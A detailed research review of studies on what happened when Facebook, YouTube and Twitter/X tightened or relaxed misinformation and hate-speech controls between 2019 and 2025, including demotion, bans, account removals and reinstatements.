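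One emergency measure partly closed the gap in penalties for individual users. From 5 November to 3 December, Facebook demoted posts by users who had shared several false items in the previous 30 days. Misinformation rose after the measure ended, mostly through cascades that users had started. This fits a rebound caused by ending the measure, although Facebook lifted several others in the same week. In May 2021 the company extended its penalties for repeat offenders to individual users. González-Bailón and colleagues think the gap produced the long, narrow cascades, and they suggest testing this by checking whether such cascades became less common after the May 2021 change.

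### Whether the ordinary algorithm reduces misinformation

The emergency measures also complicated an experiment running at the same time. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while the rest kept the usual algorithmic feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, which suggested that Facebook's recommender was reducing misinformation.

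Bagchi and colleagues object that Facebook was changing the "usual" feed during the experiment. They used a separate Meta dataset of news links shared at least 100 times, from more than a thousand outlets, and rated the outlets using the website Media Bias/Fact Check. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. NewsGuard's ratings gave similar results. They conclude that the temporary measures may explain a considerable part of the effect in the experiment.

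Guess and colleagues had cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This general warning answers part of the objection, but they did not tell readers that the comparison feed changed partway through the study.

For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic figure by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 units (59 / 0.76), still 22% less than the chronological feed. On these assumptions, the measures account for nearly half of the difference between the feeds. The calculation is crude because the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently. It also applies the reduction to the whole experiment, though the first six weeks came before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues found, and it assumes that the measures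 did not affect chronological feeds.

The 24% figure is harder to reconcile with the December rebound, because it is an average over four months that include the weeks when many of the measures were off. This is probably partly because the two studies track different material. Bagchi and colleagues measured links to news outlets, while most of the misinformation that González-Bailón and colleagues studied came from users, usually without a link. Facebook could have kept suppressing the outlets while posts by users recovered. But González-Bailón and colleagues found that cascades from untrustworthy sources also increased towards the end of November, and did not fall after 6 January as misinformation cascades did. An earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos found only minimal effects from the measure that favoured credible publishers. The evidence on news outlets is therefore more mixed than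 the evidence on false posts.

### When controls failed by accident

In Horwitz's account, a system that deleted or restricted high-profile posts that broke Facebook's rules accidentally stopped working in early November 2020. A data scientist reported a problem on 17 December, but engineers did not recognize the error until mid-January. By then the system had let through 3,100 highly viral posts that it should have deleted or labelled "disturbing". For about five weeks, Facebook was running its emergency measures while one of its regular controls was broken, so the label "high-intervention" slightly overstates how much it was intervening in that period.

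In March 2022 The Verge reported a different fault, in which Facebook's demotion of posts had not worked properly for months during 2021 and 2022. Such failures can be better evidence than policy changes because nobody announces them or times them to fit an election. With daily view counts for affected and unaffected posts, researchers could estimate a rebound more reliably than they can for December 2020.

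### An experiment that removed untrustworthy sources

More views of false posts do not necessarily lead more people to believe them. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment around the 2020 election that reduced how much consenting users saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure fell by about 70% on both platforms, with no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

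Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, writes in an article republished by UTS that nearly 16,000 people took part, and that for three months the researchers removed posts by the untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of them. The ten outcomes on each platform included belief in false claims, polarization and trust in the media. He also reports that, in data on all US adults, such sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of the content from these sources.

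Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, thinks the people who see such content mostly hold strong views already and may seek it out. In University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*, she says changes to the algorithms hugely affect what people see and do in their feeds but don't influence their political opinions. Garrett (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*. He combined records of people's online activity with two large panel surveys, one on the 2020 election and one on COVID-19. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

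Rizoiu calls the experiment good science but warns against reading too much into it. The treatment removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, a small change compared with attitudes formed over decades. Facebook's emergency measures had also already cleaned up the comparison group's feed. A source counted as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had flagged it at least twice, and much misleading material never gets checked. By one estimate, unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the impact of content that fact-checkers had flagged. Participants were volunteers. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

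The Facebook experiment targeted Pages, groups and web domains, but users had started most of the large misinformation cascades, usually without links. The treatment would therefore have missed much of the misinformation that rebounded in December.

Results also differ between platforms. A later experiment on X found that its algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological one. Clementson (2026) cites both that experiment and the earlier Facebook one in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, and argues that studies of persuasion miss a second effect. Ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what will spread, and this gradually changes what is available for everyone to see. An experiment that cleans up about 8,000 feeds can't detect this effect, because people who post misinformation keep almost their entire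 audience and have no reason to change what they write.

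## YouTube's demotion of conspiracy videos since 2019

Unlike Facebook, which switched its emergency measures on and off within months, YouTube has demoted conspiracy videos continuously since January 2019. Its record is therefore mostly evidence about whether harmful material can return while a control is still on. YouTube also used to remove false claims about COVID-19 and the 2020 election but has since dropped both rules. Those changes are closer to a test of relaxing controls, but the evidence on them is limited.

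### How a video becomes "borderline"

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos promoting fake miracle cures, claiming that the Earth is flat, or making false claims about 9/11. The company expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos and began with a very small set in the United States. The videos stayed on the site, where people could still find them through search, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

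YouTube first has outside evaluators watch a video and assess, among other things, whether it is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. Different people enforce the site's rules, according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* adds that each video gets up to nine opinions and that doctors help to judge medical claims. YouTube combines the answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline. It then trains a classifier to predict the evaluators' decisions and runs it on the rest of the site, hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. YouTube said in 2021 that the recommender demotes every video the classifier marks as borderline, but did not say by how much.

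YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019) reported that US views of borderline content from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. By December, the company was reporting a 70% fall in watch time. The 70% figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, and covers only recommendations for channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. It leaves out views that came through subscriptions, searches and links on other sites. YouTube also decides what counts as borderline, so outsiders can't check the number.

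YouTube extended the policy to all its markets by March 2021. The company aims to keep views of borderline content recommended from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to below 0.5%, and warns that consumption may "go up and down" while changes to the recommender take effect.

### An outside audit, and a rise with the policy still on

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020) is the best independent record of the first year. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid studied the recommender that picks the next video when autoplay is on. Starting from 250 of the most subscribed English-language channels, they followed recommendations until they had 12,000 channels, then kept about 1,100 that dealt with news and information. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each channel and collected the first 20 recommendations beside it. They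 kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and ended up with more than 8 million recommendations.

The researchers collected the data without logging in, so it covers only what YouTube recommended to viewers with no watch history. YouTube probably recommended more conspiracy videos to people who had already watched them.

To find the conspiracy videos, the researchers trained a classifier on roughly 1,100 examples, about half of them conspiratorial. It used each video's transcript, title, description, tags and top 200 comments, plus a separate measure of how toxic or incoherent the comments were. On 340 videos the researchers labelled by hand, it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial ones, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial. The researchers counted only videos scoring above 0.5 and weighted each by its probability of being conspiratorial.

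At the end of 2018, nearly 10% of the recommendations were for conspiracy videos. The share began to fall consistently in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% at the start of June, about 70% below its peak and roughly the drop YouTube reported. But the data begin less than four months before YouTube's announcement and include what the researchers call a "conspiracy boom", so some of the fall might have happened anyway. YouTube's own 70% figure has the same weakness because its baseline is January.

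The researchers also weighted each recommendation by the source video's view count, since a link beside a popular video reaches more people. On this measure, conspiracy recommendations rose steadily after a low in May 2019. By February 2020 they were only 40% less common than at the time of the announcement, although YouTube was still demoting borderline videos and said publicly that it was.

Faddoul and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the rebound. Creators may have learned to avoid the classifier, YouTube may have replaced human checks with less accurate automatic ones, or it may have quietly relaxed its criteria because users were unhappy or less engaged. In the third case, the videos would have returned because YouTube relaxed the control, and in the first two, because the control was failing.

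But most of the channels that rose were different from those that had fallen. Ten channels supplied over 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. The share from five others grew from under 0.5% to 25%: Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, After Skool and The Nimitz Encounters. The researchers suspect that most of these five benefited from a trusted status. YouTube named Fox News among the "authoritative" sources it was promoting at the time, so that promotion may have raised some of the videos YouTube was trying to demote.

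Another possible explanation is that the classifier made mistakes about these particular channels. Comments carried about half the weight in its decisions, and a factual report about UFOs can attract many comments about aliens. Another team found that 28 of the flagged videos came from mainstream news channels. Most were about UFOs, and some were probably false alarms, including one titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens". Weighting by probability corrects for such errors on average, but it may not correct for them within large news and science channels. The fall of the ten original channels is therefore fairly certain, but the size of the later rise is much less so.

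The audit found few recommendations for videos about flat Earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three subjects YouTube had named, and none for conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus. YouTube still recommended videos about QAnon, religious prophecy and secret ancient technology. Faddoul and colleagues conclude that YouTube could suppress a topic when it chose to, and that the gaps in suppression came more from policy than from technology.

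### Whether people shared the videos less on other sites

People can still share links to a demoted video on other sites. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) therefore examined links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit from October 2018 to May 2019, about four months on either side of YouTube's announcement. They used a public sample of 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts.

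They tracked the 6,752 conspiracy videos from the audit, all videos by 80 channels that had produced many of them, and videos by 69 "alternative influence" channels, which offer politically extreme commentary. Mainstream news videos served as the comparison group. For each group and each site they fitted this model:

ln(v + 1) = β₁ ln(V + 1) + β₂ ln(u + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

Here v is the number of links to the group on a given day, u is that number for the day before, and V is the number of links to any YouTube video on the given day. T is 0 before the announcement and 1 afterwards, so β₃ measures a sudden jump. d is the number of days since the announcement, so β₄ measures a gradual change. For the conspiracy videos, β₄ was −0.0079 on Twitter and −0.0059 on Reddit, which the researchers interpreted as about 0.7% fewer shares each day.

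The table gives the change in each group's average share of all YouTube links, along with what the model found:

| Group | Twitter | Reddit | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | −21% | −41% | Downward trend on both sites |
| Alternative influence channels | −5% | −19% | Downward trend on both sites |
| Conspiracy channels | +29% | +5% | No trend; a jump of about 16% on Reddit |
| Mainstream news | +46% | +19% | Upward trend on both sites; a jump on Reddit |

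Conspiracy channels appear to gain 29% on Twitter, but the model shows no significant change. This may be because YouTube removed a feature on 1 February 2019 that automatically tweeted a creator's new uploads. Links to YouTube dropped sharply, so a group that lost fewer links than average would gain share even if no one shared it more.

The way videos were selected for the list may exaggerate the fall in links to individual conspiracy videos. A video could get onto the list only if YouTube was recommending it often. Once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could join the list, while people shared the old ones less as they aged. Links to listed videos would then fall even if people were sharing conspiracy videos as much as ever. The channel list, which includes everything those 80 channels uploaded, shows no fall. But it has the opposite bias, because it covers only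 channels that were still active when the researchers collected their videos.

The timing also fits poorly with a causal explanation. A separate report from Queensland University of Technology found that recommendations for alternative influence channels fell from 7.8% to 0.4% of its sample in mid-February, but sharing of their videos didn't clearly decline until mid-May. Buntain and colleagues acknowledge such problems and avoid a firm causal claim. They also note that they measured shares rather than views, so the videos could have had as many views as before. Their study weakly supports the idea that demotion on one site reduces sharing on others, and it gives no sign that people compensated by sharing the demoted videos more.

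Removing a video can lead people to share copies of it or turn to other sites, at least for a while. After YouTube took down the anti-vaccine film *Plandemic* on 5 May 2020, people on Twitter linked to re-uploaded copies for the rest of the month, and some switched to BitChute, a lightly moderated video site. Buntain and colleagues think demotion might have avoided this, which is plausible but hard to test with a single film.

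### The viewers whom demotion hardly touches

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022; published in *Science Advances* in 2023) examined who was still watching such channels after YouTube began demoting conspiracy videos. The study followed 1,181 Americans from July to December 2020, using a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the US population. They used experts' lists of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized, and "extremist" channels, such as those run by white supremacists.

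About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. Because 0.6% of this sample is about seven people, the detailed figures for extremist channels are based on very few viewers.

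Viewing was strongly associated with attitudes that most participants had reported in a survey two years earlier. People who scored high on hostile sexism spent far more time on both kinds of channel. Racial resentment also predicted viewing when the researchers tested it separately, but not once they controlled for hostile sexism.

Chen and colleagues then searched for "rabbit holes", in which YouTube leads someone towards more extreme videos than they were looking for. They counted a video visit only if the person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and subscribed to no channels of that type. Only 0.01% of video visits met these conditions, and they came from 3% of participants.

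The study has no data on viewing or recommendations from before 2019, so it can't rule out that some of the committed viewers discovered these channels through recommendations when YouTube promoted them more freely. It also didn't cover viewing on phones. Three percent of participants in under six months could still mean a lot of people across all of YouTube.

By 2020, most of the audience for alternative and extremist channels had ways to reach them other than YouTube's recommendations. Subscribers to the channel being watched accounted for 61% of views of alternative channels and 55% of views of extremist ones. Including people who subscribed to any channel of the same type raises those figures to 93% and 85%. About half of all views came directly after a visit to a page outside YouTube, and 9% of views of extremist channels followed a visit to a fringe social network such as Gab or 4chan.

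These figures give a rough estimate of how many more views demotion could have removed. Non-subscribers accounted for 45% of the views of extremist channels, and 53% of views began on YouTube. If non-subscribers were as likely as subscribers to arrive from outside YouTube, only about 24% of views (0.45 × 0.53) came from non-subscribers already on the site, and some of those used search. The same calculation for alternative channels gives about 19%. So even if YouTube had stopped recommending these channels to non-subscribers, they would have kept at least three quarters of the views they still had. The estimate doesn't include the views YouTube had already taken away in 2019.

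This remaining audience makes a return easier. A channel that keeps its subscribers usually keeps some income, which gives its owner a reason to continue uploading. Its viewers also still post links elsewhere. And because YouTube's recommender works partly by matching people with similar viewing habits, loyal viewers keep supplying data on who else might like the channel. If YouTube ended the demotion tomorrow, the recommender would have new videos to recommend and good data on who might watch them.

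The channels' growth would depend on whether non-subscribers want to watch them. Chen and colleagues emphasize that non-subscribers rarely followed these recommendations, but non-subscribers also rarely saw them. Subscribers to alternative channels received 53% of the recommendations for such videos and made 67% of the clicks, so they were about 1.8 times as likely as non-subscribers to click on a given recommendation. For extremist channels, the ratio was only about 1.2. The numbers are small, and the non-subscribers who saw such recommendations were probably more interested than the average person, but these ratios are some reason to doubt that everyone who might watch has already subscribed.

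Bisbee, Brown and colleagues examined what YouTube recommended to 361 users in November and December 2020, almost two years after it began demoting borderline content. They found that users who doubted the legitimacy of the presidential election were more likely to be recommended videos about election fraud. The average viewer may see few such videos while the people most receptive to them see considerably more.

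### Ending the ban on false claims about the 2020 election

In December 2020, YouTube went beyond demotion and began removing videos that claimed fraud had changed the result of the presidential election. Tubefilter's *YouTube's Election Conspiracies Ban Slashed Spread Of Misinformation On Twitter And Facebook* reports on a New York University study that found such misinformation also declined on Twitter and Facebook. Both sites were changing their own rules that winter, so the decline there can't all be attributed to YouTube's ban.

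YouTube ended this ban on 2 June 2023. In a statement quoted by Poynter (2023), it said that removals curbed some misinformation but could limit political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence". Many journalists and experts expected a flood of election denial.

In *Changes in YouTube's Content Moderation Policy Had Little Detectable Impact on Election Denial Content*, Pisharody, Norton and colleagues found no significant short-term change in the number of election denial videos, or of channels posting them, after YouTube changed its moderation policy in 2023. They built a list of phrases typical of election denial and counted the matching videos from the end of April to the start of July. They then used a regression discontinuity, which fits separate trends to the days just before and after a change and looks for a gap where they meet. Election denial did not increase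 on public Facebook pages or in 90 far-right and conspiracy groups on Telegram either.

The data were biased towards finding a rise, since YouTube was deleting such videos before 2 June and keeping them afterwards, which makes the failure to find one more convincing. But the researchers collected at most five pages of results per search, which could hide growth in popular phrases, and they counted videos rather than views. For YouTube searches, they estimated an increase of 25%, with a range from a 17% fall to a 155% rise, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

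Pisharody and colleagues suggest that banned creators had little reason to come back. Many had spent more than two years building audiences on other sites, and YouTube did not restore their old accounts or videos. YouTube also still prohibited claims about upcoming elections, and there was no national election that year to raise interest.

YouTube stopped removing these videos but still demoted borderline content and favoured authoritative sources, so the recommender probably continued to hold many of them back. The study therefore tests what happens when a platform replaces removal with something like demotion, after the videos have been absent for a long time and with the banned creators still gone. Its results are encouraging about that change, but they don't show what would happen if YouTube also stopped demoting the videos.

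### The 2025 offer to banned creators

In September 2025, YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that creators banned under the old election and COVID-19 rules would get a chance to rejoin. Associated Press' *YouTube To Start Bringing Back Creators Banned for COVID-19 and Election Misinformation* reported that both sets of rules had already ended. The Express Tribune's *YouTube faces scrutiny over Biden administration censorship pressure* lists the political commentators Steve Bannon, Dan Bongino and Sebastian Gorka among those YouTube had permanently banned.

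In October, YouTube opened a pilot that lets some banned creators request a new channel. They must wait a year after their ban, and YouTube says not everyone who has waited is eligible. The company considers how serious the original violations were and how the person has behaved since, including off the site. Accepted creators start with no subscribers, according to PPC Land's *YouTube launches pilot program for terminated creators*. They may re-upload old videos that comply with the current rules and can eventually earn advertising money, but a second ban is final.

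Some banned creators tried to return before YouTube invited them. According to a headline in Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, YouTube banned Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes again immediately after Alphabet's letter. There appears to be no public list of who has returned, and nobody seems to have published data on the returning creators' audiences. It is therefore unknown whether the offer has increased the reach of election or COVID-19 misinformation.

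YouTube's terms for returning creators probably slow any rebound. Returning creators lose their old subscriptions, and subscriptions supplied more than half of the views in Chen and colleagues' data. At first, they must depend on search, recommendations to strangers and links from elsewhere. Someone with a large following on another site could rebuild an audience quickly, but a minor figure might never do so. Early view counts would therefore partly reflect how many fans a creator had kept during the ban. Researchers would need to know where the views came from to measure the recommender's contribution, and YouTube normally shows that only to the channel's owner. Twitter's reinstatements under Elon Musk are easier to study because banned users got their old accounts back.

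## Twitter's mass removals of 2021 and the reinstatements under Musk

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts within days of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Nearly two years later, its new owner, Elon Musk, reinstated tens of thousands of banned users. Few platforms have removed and then restored so many accounts so publicly. The removals were sudden and aimed mostly at people spreading election conspiracy theories, while the reinstatements came with mass layoffs and looser rules for everyone, so the second event did not simply reverse the first. Soon afterwards, the company closed the data feed researchers had used to study both.

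### The removal of 70,000 accounts

On 8 January 2021 Twitter banned Donald Trump and began removing accounts that had spread false claims about the election, including those of prominent conservative activists and followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe and colleagues (2024) measured how tweeting of links to sites known to spread misinformation changed afterwards in a panel of US users. They had matched these users to voter records, which kept bots out.

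Twitter removed 1,361 of the panel's 599,686 members between 8 and 12 January, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. Those members had posted 24% of the panel's misinformation and about 4% of its content overall. That is roughly 20 times as much content per person as everyone else, and 140 times as much misinformation.

Misinformation dropped sharply after the removals, and the absence of the removed users explains only part of the drop. About 26% of the remaining panel members had followed at least one removed account, and these followers also retweeted less misinformation afterwards, partly because they could no longer retweet the removed accounts. Many heavy sharers also left voluntarily. *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024) reports that the number of "super sharers", about 600 people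 in the top 0.1% for misinformation, fell by more than half. The number of people sharing QAnon material fell from about 650 to 200 in two weeks.

McCabe and colleagues say they can't estimate how much of this the removals caused, because the removals coincided with the attack and its aftermath. Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that misinformation fell as soon as Trump won in 2016, but stayed fairly high after the 2020 election until 6 January, so fading interest after the election doesn't explain the drop well. But Congress certified Joe Biden's win that same week, and he took office on the 20th, which removed much of the point of arguing that the result could still change. The violence may also have shamed some people into silence. Either effect would show up most among followers of the removed accounts, because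 they were already sharing more misinformation than other users. The finding is therefore more certain for the loss of the removed users' own posts than for the effect on their followers.

Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, followed a smaller group for longer. They collected two years of tweets from users they had surveyed around the election, and compared 762 of those accounts with matched Reddit accounts that had shared similar news in 2020. For each day, they placed each account on a scale from liberal to conservative based on the news sites it linked to.

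Just after the removals, the Twitter users shared more partisan news, a shift about as large as moving from the *Washington Post* to HuffPost. It faded within a few weeks, and the group then kept drifting towards the centre through 2021. On Reddit, partisanship dropped at once and the longer trend did not change. Reddit users lived through the same news, so the end of the election can't easily explain the slow change on Twitter. However, the Twitter group includes only people who were still active and sharing news in 2021, and conservatives were more likely to have left by then. Buntain and Snegovaya warn against reading the result as causal. They also found little sign of users moving elsewhere, with 16 accounts linking to Gab, BitChute or Parler before the removals and 23 afterwards.

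### Vaccine misinformation grew under enforcement

Twitter's campaign against vaccine misinformation lasted much longer and seems to have achieved much less. The company announced on 16 December 2020 that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in March 2021 it added a "five strikes" system that ended in a ban. It stopped enforcing these rules on 23 November 2022. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues collected more than 400 million tweets about the vaccines for *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) and sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom.

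Communities sceptical of vaccines produced about 25% of these tweets before enforcement began and about 60% by the end of 2022. Other users also retweeted them more, from roughly once per 500 followers to once per 200.

The researchers fitted a model to each community's tweets from before enforcement, projected it forward and compared the projection with what happened. The table gives some results for the five-strikes period, with odds ratios in the middle column. If a community had been on course to produce 10% of vaccine tweets, a ratio of 0.36 means that it produced about 4% instead, and a ratio of 3.58 means about 28%.

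| Community | Odds ratio for its share of vaccine tweets | Retweets per follower |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent US vaccine sceptics | 0.78 | +40% |
| US right-wing leaders, including Trump | 0.36 | +16% |
| US right-wing influencers | 3.58 | +12% |
| US right-wing commentators | 2.74 | +88% |

The communities that Twitter had targeted most directly posted less, but their neighbours posted more, with odds ratios of 5.3 for Canadian sceptics and 4.9 for a community of sceptical doctors. Broniatowski and colleagues blame Twitter's design. Anyone on Twitter can retweet anyone else, so when one route for a claim is blocked, people can quickly spread it by another. They think Facebook's more layered structure gives a platform somewhat more control. They also suspect a backlash, because sceptics talked more about civil liberties and politics as enforcement went on, but they call this evidence tentative.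 The prominent sceptics posted less while each follower retweeted them more, which is consistent with a smaller and angrier group.

The rise from 25% to 60% may overstate the policy's failure. The figure is a share, so it also rises if health agencies and other vaccine supporters lose interest, as many probably did once most willing people had their doses. Governments were meanwhile introducing vaccine mandates, which gave sceptics a reason to keep posting. Broniatowski and colleagues reply that an outside event could mask a successful policy only if it began at the right moment, affected sceptics alone and lasted for two years. Mandates come fairly close to meeting those conditions. The researchers also ran an analysis using Twitter's monthly counts of removed posts and accounts, and it mostly agreed with the first. Enforcement clearly didn't stop vaccine scepticism from growing, but these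 data can't rule out that it slowed the growth.

McCabe and colleagues appear to contradict Broniatowski and colleagues, mostly because the two teams measured different things. Both found that removed accounts and their closest associates produced less. But McCabe and colleagues tracked individual followers for a few weeks as the election dispute was ending, while Broniatowski and colleagues tracked whole communities for nearly two years, on a subject that was only becoming important in January 2021. Removing the worst offenders may work much better on a fading topic than on a growing one, where new people arrive to replace them.

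### The amnesty and the softer rules

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. In November he reinstated several famous accounts, including Trump's, and then asked users to vote on a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts. Fortune (2022) reported that about 72% voted in favour. Musk said the amnesty would begin the following week and exclude accounts that had broken the law or engaged in "egregious spam".

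Twitter relaxed its rules over a longer period. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) lists the main changes. Twitter dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation and disbanded its Trust and Safety Advisory Council. It also stopped removing much hateful content and said its recommender would demote it instead, an approach it called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". In April 2023 it deleted a rule against deliberately misgendering transgender people. A few months later it scrapped its policies on election misinformation and on false claims during wars, disasters and other crises.

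Twitter's definition of hate speech otherwise stayed much the same, but its penalties changed greatly. The company suspended 104,565 accounts for hateful conduct in the first half of 2022 and 2,326 in the second half of 2024, a fall of about 98%. For hate speech, Twitter mostly replaced a stronger control with a weaker one, similar to what YouTube did with election denial in 2023.

It's also unclear how strong the old control was. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) saved every public tweet from 21 September 2022, about five weeks before the takeover. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them using Twitter's own definition of hate speech. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than other tweets, and this was also true of those that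 called for violence.

Most of those five months came after the takeover, so the 80% figure doesn't reflect the old management alone. But an earlier study found that only 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 had disappeared after a month. Tonneau and colleagues also looked for signs that Twitter had been demoting violent hate, which should have reduced its early engagement, but those tweets received no less than comparable ones. A policy that removed so little can't have directly held back much hateful content, although the threat of a ban may have discouraged some people from posting.

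### What existing users did after the takeover

Barrie (2022), in *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, compared engagement with the same accounts before and after the purchase. Twitter doesn't normally disclose when an account gets a blue tick, but two developers had published a list of about 138,000 accounts that bought one between 9 and 11 November 2022.

The list let him separate any effect of the tick from the effect of the takeover. He selected the 961 accounts on it that were most central to far-right networks and gathered about 4.8 million of their tweets, going back to May.

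His model estimates how each account's daily retweets and likes changed after 27 October, allowing for how much the account posted that day. Retweets of the contentious accounts rose by 70% and likes by 14%. Among 933 other accounts that had bought ticks but weren't on the contentious list, retweets rose by 28% and likes by 4%. As a rough difference-in-differences, the contentious accounts' retweets rose by about a third relative to the comparison group's (1.70 / 1.28), and their likes by about 10%. The blue tick itself made no visible difference.

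Barrie thinks users who sympathized with these accounts joined Twitter or became more active because they expected Musk to relax the rules. He can't rule out that the recommender was favouring the accounts. His sample is also unusual, because people who paid for a tick in the first three days probably liked the new owner and may have been more active than most users. The US midterm elections fell on 8 November, in the middle of the period he studied, and probably helped political accounts more than others.

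Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, covered a longer period, from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. They searched for slurs in five random five-minute windows each day and discarded milder posts using Google's Perspective, which scores how toxic a text is. They checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand and found that 91 were clearly harmful. For comparison, they collected posts containing common English words such as "thing".

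| Change after the takeover | Hate posts | Ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per week | +50% | +8% |
| Likes per week | +70% | +24% |
| Likes per post | +13% | +7% |
| Reposts per post | No significant change | −27% |

Total likes on hate posts rose by about 70%, mostly because there were more hate posts. The number of hate posts rose by 50% and likes per post by 13% (1.5 × 1.13 = 1.70). Likes per post grew only slightly faster for hate posts than for ordinary posts. The gap in growth was larger for reposts, since ordinary posts lost more than a quarter of theirs and hate posts did not.

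Hickey and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the rise in total likes. They put the rise for ordinary posts at 24% in one place and 4% in another, and their abstract describes the 70% rise for hate posts as a doubling. Their sample of hate posts is also small, about 3,000 over the whole period. The weekly estimates of 2,179 before the takeover and 3,246 after it correspond to about 38 and 56 collected posts. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in eight languages, so a search for well-known slurs probably catches only a small part of the hate on the platform.

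Hate posts began to increase shortly before Musk took over, before any rules had changed. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users expected looser moderation and acted early. Some were also testing the new owner. Stray cites a count of tweets with hate terms that rose from 84 an hour in the week before the purchase to 398 an hour just after midnight on 28 October, then soon fell back.

The increase that Hickey and colleagues measured lasted much longer, but other events contributed to it. It peaked in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney. Excluding the peak week lowers the increase from 50% to 44%. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260%, compared with 42% for posts with racist slurs. Twitter also deleted its rule on misgendering in April, so the effects of the boycott and the rule change are hard to separate. Stray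 writes that hate posting collapsed in the summer of 2023, but the data end on 9 June and could cover only the start of any such fall.

### Why posts and views can move in opposite directions

Musk and his company never accepted that hate speech had become a bigger problem. Their main argument, a reasonable one, is that outsiders count posts when what matters is how often people see them. On 23 November 2022 Musk published a chart showing views of hate speech a third below their level before the October spike. On 2 December he said that they were still falling and promised weekly data, but Stray could find only one further chart, from March 2023. None of these claims came with a method or a definition of hate speech.

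Sprinklr, an analytics company, examined public posts from January and February 2023 that contained any of about 300 slurs on a list from Twitter. It found that toxic posts received a third as many views as non-toxic ones. In July 2023 Twitter, by then called X, said it had labelled more than 700,000 posts for hateful conduct, and that these had 81% less reach than a "healthy" post.

Stray concludes that both sides may be right. More hateful posts can bring fewer hateful views if the recommender demotes enough of them. Suppose that there are 50% more hateful posts than before, that X labels a fraction f of them, and that a label removes 81% of a post's views. Total hateful views are then

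1.5 × (1 − 0.81f)

times their old level. Views stay level if X labels about 41% of hateful posts, and fall by a third, as Musk claimed, if it labels about 69%.

Labels alone probably did not reach that many posts, judging by X's published figures. 700,000 posts is about three days' worth of hateful tweets at the rate Tonneau and colleagues estimated for September 2022. But X may demote many posts without labelling them, and it may apply its definition more narrowly than the annotators did.

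The 81% may also exaggerate the effect of a label. X compared labelled posts with healthy ones, not with the views the same posts would have received without a label, and people who post slurs may have smaller audiences anyway. As a rough check, data from Hickey and colleagues show that hate posts averaged 2.4 likes before the takeover and ordinary posts 9.3, a gap of 74%. Afterwards the averages were 2.7 and 10.0, a gap of 73%. The gap in likes was therefore already about as large before the new policy as the gaps X and Sprinklr reported, and it barely changed under the policy.

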